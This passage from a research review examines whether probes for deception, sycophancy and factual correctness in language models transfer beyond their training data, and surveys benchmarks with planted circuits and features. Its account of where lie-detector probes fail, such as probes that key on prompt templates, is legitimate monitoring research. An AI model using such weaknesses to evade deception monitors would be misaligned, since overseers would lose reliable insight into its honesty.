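Natarajan and colleagues selected the best single probe using held-out items from three of the ten datasets, so its score isn't a pure transfer result. The 0.797 is even more optimistic, because they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing all the scores, and the highest of 16 scores will be partly luck. To check how much, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

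They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of 16, but was among the top three on only eight. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but this only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that a developer could reach 0.797 without first seeing the results. On one dataset about lying under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374 and the best targeted one 0.697, which is still too low to rely on.

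Another approach gives the probe less information, so it has less opportunity to learn a dataset's quirks. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions as various characters, such as a spin doctor or a whistleblower. They averaged the model's activity for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They then reduced each text in their evaluation datasets to its positions along these directions and trained probes on those three numbers.

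On five deception and five sycophancy datasets, this improved most of the transfer scores and lowered some of the within-dataset scores. This is the expected pattern if the ordinary probes had partly relied on quirks of their own datasets. However, some test sets are very small, with as few as 22 items.

The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The clusters might reflect two kinds of sycophancy, but three of the five datasets come from the same benchmark, so the clusters may also reflect who built the data.

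### Removing shortcuts from the training data

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the specific shortcuts that probes learn, using 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as a character who would get them wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version of the data, every false answer comes after a character's instructions and every true answer comes after the assistant's, so a probe could tell them apart from the instructions alone. The team therefore made a second version in which both answers come after the character's instructions. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to identify the false answers, particularly in the second version.

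To find out why, they built three datasets in which the truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model considers a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

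Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests. A new linear probe by von Klinski and colleagues passed all three, but its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so the compliance test was not entirely different from its training data.

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts before training. In Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, a model answers a question, and the researchers then add the word "True" or "False" after its answer. The probe has to say whether the added word is right:

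| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Agrees |
| Correct | False | Disagrees |
| Wrong | True | Disagrees |
| Wrong | False | Agrees |

The four cases are equally common, so the added word alone doesn't help predict the label. Length alone no longer helps either, even if correct answers tend to be shorter, because half of the short answers have the label "agrees" and half have "disagrees".

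They trained these probes only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared them with ordinary probes that classify answers as right or wrong. Each cell gives the AUROC of the four-case probe, then that of the ordinary probe:

| Model | TriviaQA (home) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
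| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The four-case probes did better than the ordinary probes in five of the six transfers, although the ordinary probes did better on the dataset they were trained on for two of the three models. This pattern is consistent with the ordinary probes having relied on shortcuts that work only on TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read the model's activity at different positions, one at the added word and the other at the end of the answer, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

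The design may not remove every shortcut either. These probes are small neural networks, which can learn combinations such as "short answer and True, or long answer and False". If correct answers are usually shorter, that rule beats guessing even if the model has no internal representation of correctness. A linear probe can use this combination only if the model already represents it. The linear method that performed best on the training dataset scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on the outside datasets. This transfer is weaker, but harder to attribute to such a rule.

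### Perfect transfer with a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much stronger results. Nyoma collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 36 facts, 12 each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two.

However, every lie used the same role-playing template, which began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe could have scored 1.0 by recognising the template, as Nyoma acknowledges. Changing the subject couldn't reveal this, because the template stayed the same. A better test would train the probe on the role-playing prompts and test it on another kind of lie. In a separate experiment, Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, and the average AUROC was 0.821.

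The layer-by-layer scores are another warning sign. Nyoma's probe scored at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, where a model has done little processing. Probes can score this well by picking up on wording, as Kwon (2026) shows in *They Infer What You Meant*. Kwon trained probes to tell whether someone who shares their work wants praise or criticism. When the wording gave away the answer, the probe was perfect at every layer. After Kwon removed this clue, accuracy fell to 74% at layer 6 but stayed at 100% at layer 24.

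Kwon's main dataset consists of templates too, but both versions of each message end with identical words, and the probe reads the model's activity after that shared ending. Kwon also trained the probe with one pair of phrasings left out at a time, then tested it on that pair. A classifier that counted words scored 48% on the new phrasings, about the same as guessing.

Kwon wrote 23 messages without the templates, including one from someone who had been sober for six months and wanted to tell somebody. The template-trained probe classified them all correctly. This is a more relevant test than Nyoma's change of subject, because recognising the template wouldn't help. But the test is small, and a probe with a true accuracy of 85% would get all 23 right about one time in forty. Kwon wrote both the templates and the new messages, and calls the result a "smoke test". A few hundred messages from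 other people would be much better evidence.

### Control tasks and prompt-only baselines

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always a number. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise which label belongs to which word. They then calculated

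selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could have got its score largely by memorising. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model stores information. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

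Other researchers have criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language and may make the control task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probed model had random parameters, so the control score depends partly on the model's activity, not only on the probe's capacity to memorise.

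Control tasks also can't detect a clue that actually predicts the label. For example, a control task with random labels would not have revealed that Nyoma's lies shared a template. To find such clues, researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt.

In their main experiment, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad used probes to test whether models process questions about knowledge differently from questions that require reasoning. They grouped eight exam subjects, including anatomy and world history, as knowledge, and eight others, including formal logic and algebra, as reasoning. In five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the probes identified the right group for subjects left out of training, with scores from 0.773 to 0.825.

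A classifier that saw only short sequences of letters from the prompts scored 0.755. Probes trained on the model's internal activity scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher. To make the comparison fair, the researchers reduced both the text and the activity to 64 numbers and used the same kind of classifier. To test whether the probes' advantage was more than luck, they repeated the analysis for all 12,870 ways of dividing 16 subjects into two groups of eight. Depending on the model, between 18% and 44% of these divisions gave the internal probe at least as large an advantage.

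This doesn't prove that the models lack a general difference between knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers planted a strong artificial signal in one model's activity, their full procedure missed it in all ten attempts. With only 16 subjects, it might miss a real signal too. But the wording of the questions predicts the groups nearly as well as the probes do, so the high probe scores are not evidence of a general difference.

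### What a causal follow-up adds

Even a probe that transfers to new data and beats a prompt-only classifier doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activity while it writes:

h′ = h + α·d

where d is the direction and α sets how strongly to push. If the model uses the information, its behaviour should change in the predicted way, and random directions of the same size should have less effect.

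Kwon tried this with Qwen2.5-3B, which often criticised work when the user wanted praise. Steering raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65% to 98%. On the hand-written messages, the share rose from 62% to 100%, so the causal result also held outside the templates. None of 48 random directions matched the effect, though one came close. Reversing the steering changed 14 of 24 replies with the probe's direction and 13 with the best random direction.

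Steering also had almost no effect at layer 24, where the probe was perfect, and worked only from about layer 28 onward. A single failed steering attempt therefore can't show that a model ignores the information.

Kwon also tested a probe that distinguished users who wanted support from users who wanted practical help with 71% to 86% accuracy, but found no good evidence that the probe's direction had a causal role. In the two models where Kwon compared steering along this direction with steering along random ones, some random directions changed the replies more.

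Steering results are also a reason for caution about general truth directions. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions that they hadn't used to find the directions. They measured the log of the ratio between the right answer's probability and that of a plausible wrong answer. Domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average (an increase of about 5% in the ratio itself), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (a decrease of about 7%).

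The effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophancy. Still, the direction that best detected lies across datasets was worse than most of the narrow ones at making the model truthful. A developer could use it to monitor a model, but its success as a detector isn't evidence that the model uses it to generate text.

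## Checking methods on models whose mechanism is known

Even when a circuit passes a transfer test, researchers don't have the model's true circuit to compare it with. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Some researchers therefore build models around a mechanism they chose, then check whether interpretability methods find it.

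### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns elementwise operations, which change the value at each position separately, into feed-forward networks. It turns select-aggregate operations, which average the values at selected positions, into attention heads.

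One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x(i) = 1 if token i is "x", otherwise 0

frac(i) = average of is_x over positions 1 to i

For the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into a feed-forward network or attention head, using a library of hand-made parts.
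4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each one runs after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the example, the residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the answer. The correct circuit is one feed-forward network followed by one attention head, so it is easy to check whether a method has found it.

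The weights of a Tracr model look nothing like those of a trained model. Most are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained models seem to pack many features into the same dimensions (superposition). Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another network to recover a Tracr model's program from its weights, and more than 70% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the original. Nobody can do this for an ordinary language model, so a method's success on a Tracr model is weak evidence that it will work on an ordinary model.

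Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program that counts "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, and it seemed to store each token's target position differently. Training that makes a compiled model more natural can therefore also change the mechanism that researchers thought they knew. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

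### InterpBench

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more natural weights without losing the known mechanism. They trained 86 small transformers, 85 to follow Tracr programs and one to follow a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

They first pair each variable in the program with a component of the new model. During training, they run both on one input, but replace the variable and its component with the values they take on a second input. The new model has to give the same answer as the program. This doesn't stop other components from influencing the answer, so they also swap the activity of components outside the circuit and penalise any change that results:

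total loss = behaviour loss + interchange loss + w × strictness loss

The behaviour loss covers runs without swaps, and w is the weight of the new penalty. For the 16 main models, training continued until they passed both kinds of swap on all the validation data.

The resulting models look more natural than Tracr's. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed similarly to those of an ordinary model trained on the same task. But the models are very small, and each does only one thing. The planted circuits may also be incomplete, because some answers changed when the team set components outside them to zero. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may be "not entirely true", though zero ablation is also known to be unreliable.

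They then compared methods for finding circuits. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and removes those that barely matter. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that decides which components to keep. Earlier tests, some on Tracr models, had found little difference between the two, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG, the gradient method that Rai and colleagues used, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. EAP, a simpler version that relies on a single gradient, did poorly.

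This ranking could be an artefact of how the models were built. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. Small gradients would handicap subnetwork probing and EAP, which depend on gradients, but ordinary models might not have this problem. EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well, so small gradients don't handicap every gradient method.

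*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 circuits derived from InterpBench to test whether language models can explain what each of 163 components does.

### MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark has one track for locating circuits and another for locating variables.

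Since nobody knows the true circuits of these models, the first track relies on faithfulness. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections. Zero is best. Unlike the shortfall rule of Rai and colleagues, CMD penalises a circuit that overshoots the full model. A second measure rewards high faithfulness instead.

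Gradient-based attribution methods and mask optimisation performed best on this track, and EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, was the best on average. On indirect object sentences in Qwen-2.5, one version of EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.03, the same as mask optimisation, compared with 0.72 for random circuits.

In the second track, researchers propose an algorithm and try to find the algorithm's variables inside the model. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. If researchers replace its "carry" variable with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

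Methods differ in what they swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the proposed algorithm to learn directions in the model's activity. Another method learns which individual neurons to swap (here, single numbers in the model's activity). The same selection method also works on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The table gives average accuracy over layers and types of swap, in percent:

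| What researchers swap | Answer position, colour questions (Gemma 2) | Answer position, science questions (Gemma 2) | Answer position, science questions (Llama 3.1) | Carried 1 in addition (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 79 | 76 | 74 | 52 |
| Selected neurons | 56 | 63 | 69 | 52 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 48 | 54 | 55 | 41 |
| All activity at that point | 43 | 43 | 47 | 35 |

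Autoencoder features did no better than raw neurons overall, and here they did worse. The low scores for the carried 1 are ambiguous, because the models may not add by carrying a 1. On a model with a planted addition algorithm, the same scores would clearly count against the methods.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on an open competition using MIB, found that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this track. The improvement may be real progress, but a more flexible method also has more ways to make a proposed algorithm fit.

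### Do planted and ordinary models rank methods the same way?

MIB allows a direct comparison, because Mueller and colleagues also ran their circuit methods on a model with a planted indirect object circuit. There they could measure how well each method separates the connections that are in the circuit from the rest, as an AUROC. Some of the results were:

| Method | Planted model (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD, lower is better) |
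|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The same version of EAP-IG ranks first on the planted model and on Qwen, and close to first on GPT-2. The rankings of the other methods agree less across models. Exact patching, for example, is the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the planted model.

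Across all ten methods, the rounded scores give a ρ of −0.08 between the planted model and GPT-2, 0.62 between the planted model and Qwen, and 0.31 between GPT-2 and Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of its erratic results. Without exact patching, the three correlations are 0.29, 0.53 and 0.71, so the correlation between the two ordinary models is stronger than the correlation between either of them and the planted model. But with only nine or ten methods, several of them closely related, these figures are very uncertain. Fisher's approximation gives an interval of about −0.7 to 0.6 for the −0.08.

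The comparison also uses different measures, AUROC for the planted model and CMD for the two ordinary ones. EAP with mean ablation beats EAP with counterfactual ablation on the planted model and loses to it on both ordinary ones. CMD uses counterfactual ablation, so it is probably biased towards circuits found the same way, while AUROC has no such bias. Calculating CMD on the planted model as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

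Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, avoid this problem by using nearly the same measure everywhere. They ran four methods on 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench and four that other researchers had already studied in ordinary language models. Each method ran 30 times per task, with a different random seed and 100 prompts each time, which produced 1,680 circuits. Every circuit was as large as the reference circuit for its task, meaning the planted one or the published one. They then checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. (For one ordinary task, they checked whether the answer was valid instead.)

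EAP-IG had the highest average on all ten planted tasks, but on only one of the four ordinary ones. On the other three, it trailed the best method by at most about 3 percentage points. Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that masks connections, averaged at least 93% on every planted task but only 33% on predicting the letters of acronyms in GPT-2, where the other methods scored at least 83%. This may be partly because the acronym circuits consist of whole heads instead of connections. Whatever the cause, testing Edge-SP only on the planted models would not have revealed the problem.

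This evidence suggests that tests on models with planted mechanisms can identify a strong method such as EAP-IG, but they don't reliably rank the other methods.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues were mainly interested in a different problem, which is that the wrong circuit may score higher on faithfulness than the right one. Researchers search for circuits with high faithfulness and use the same score to choose among the results, so a better search wouldn't fix this.

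They compared pairs of circuits of the same size that the same method had found for the same task. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness on one set of prompts matches the model's answers less often on another. The table shows how often this happened, depending on what the faithfulness test put in place of the activity outside the circuit:

| Replacement | InterpBench | Ordinary models |
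|---|---|---|
| Activity from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activity | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Misranking was more common in the ordinary models with all three replacements, so planted models may make faithfulness look more reliable than it is. But the tasks and circuits also differ, so planting may not explain the difference.

The misrankings in the first row are also small. In those pairs, the worse circuit matched the model's answers only 1 or 2 percentage points less often in the ordinary models, and a few tenths of a point less often in InterpBench. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so some of the reversals are probably noise. The losses can be much larger with zeros, averaging about 12 points for Edge-SP on the ordinary tasks.

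Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The test replaces the signals that a circuit normally receives from the rest of the model, so a circuit can score well because it handles the replacements well, even if it doesn't work like the model. To test this, they restored some of the original signals for 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some corrections may be due to chance, but each correction also had to hold on prompts that they hadn't used to find it.

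As the paper acknowledges, a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. In the InterpBench results, the average EAP-IG circuit matched the model's answers more often than the planted circuit did on nine of the ten planted tasks, in one case 99.8% of the time compared with 97.3%. The EAP-IG circuits can't all be identical to the planted one, so a researcher who chose by behaviour alone would often have preferred a different circuit to the true one.

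### Features that researchers planted

Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activity from a known list of features, so they can check which ones a sparse autoencoder recovers. They call this a lower-bound test, because an autoencoder that fails it is unlikely to work on a real language model. They also report that the benchmark reproduces several problems seen in language models, such as autoencoders that reconstruct activity well without learning good features.

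In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder design explained 89% of the variance in the activity on SynthSAEBench, but the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest matches was only 0.49. On a real model, researchers could have measured only the first figure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to test the benchmarks, by including deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one among those ranked. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last.

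Even a near-perfect match can be misleading. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained a good autoencoder and a deliberately poor one on the model's activity. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary entry pointed along nearly the same line, with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal also checked whether that entry became active when the feature was present.

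In the poor autoencoder, 17 of all 22 features (77%) were inert, meaning that the matching entry never became active. Only one of those 17 had passed this threshold, so the results don't support the claim in Bal's abstract that up to 77% of the features that passed it were inert. In a later, more controlled run, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 in the good one.

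All five have the same explanation. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, d and −d, and the autoencoder learned one entry for both. The entry matches both features almost perfectly if the sign is ignored, but it can be active only for the one at d. Requiring the sign to match would have excluded all five. When Bal forced the entries to take negative values, the missing features appeared in the output, so an entry that can't detect a feature can still work for steering.

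Bal's general claim is only that a close match doesn't guarantee a working feature. The exact rates come from small synthetic models with one training run per autoencoder, and Bal doesn't expect them to carry over to language models. A first trial on GPT-2 small gives little evidence about the rate there, because only 7 of 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5. One of those 7 was inert.

### When many explanations fit

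Testing methods against a planted circuit assumes that there is one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this assumption in networks small enough to list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

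They first tested every circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, as in MIB's second track, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 sets of matches that passed every swap test, with at least one for each algorithm. The usual criteria therefore weren't enough to determine which algorithm the network used or where.

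The numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit with a harmless extra neuron counts as a separate circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which puts few constraints on an explanation. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

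These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. But the interchangeable copying circuits in Pythia suggest that larger models also have several circuits that can produce the same answer. InterpBench's training discourages such alternatives by penalising any influence from outside the planted circuit, so a method's success on InterpBench doesn't show that it would work on models that have them.

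Passing a transfer test therefore can't single out one explanation. All 85 XOR circuits give the right answer on all four possible inputs, so no input can separate them. Richer tasks offer more chances to find data on which rival circuits behave differently.

A failure is also harder to interpret, because the search may have picked one of many circuits that fit the original data equally well, and another might have passed. Researchers can check this by collecting several circuits with similar faithfulness on the original data and testing them all on the new data. If only some pass, the original data was not enough to choose between them. If all fail, the model more likely does the new task in another way.
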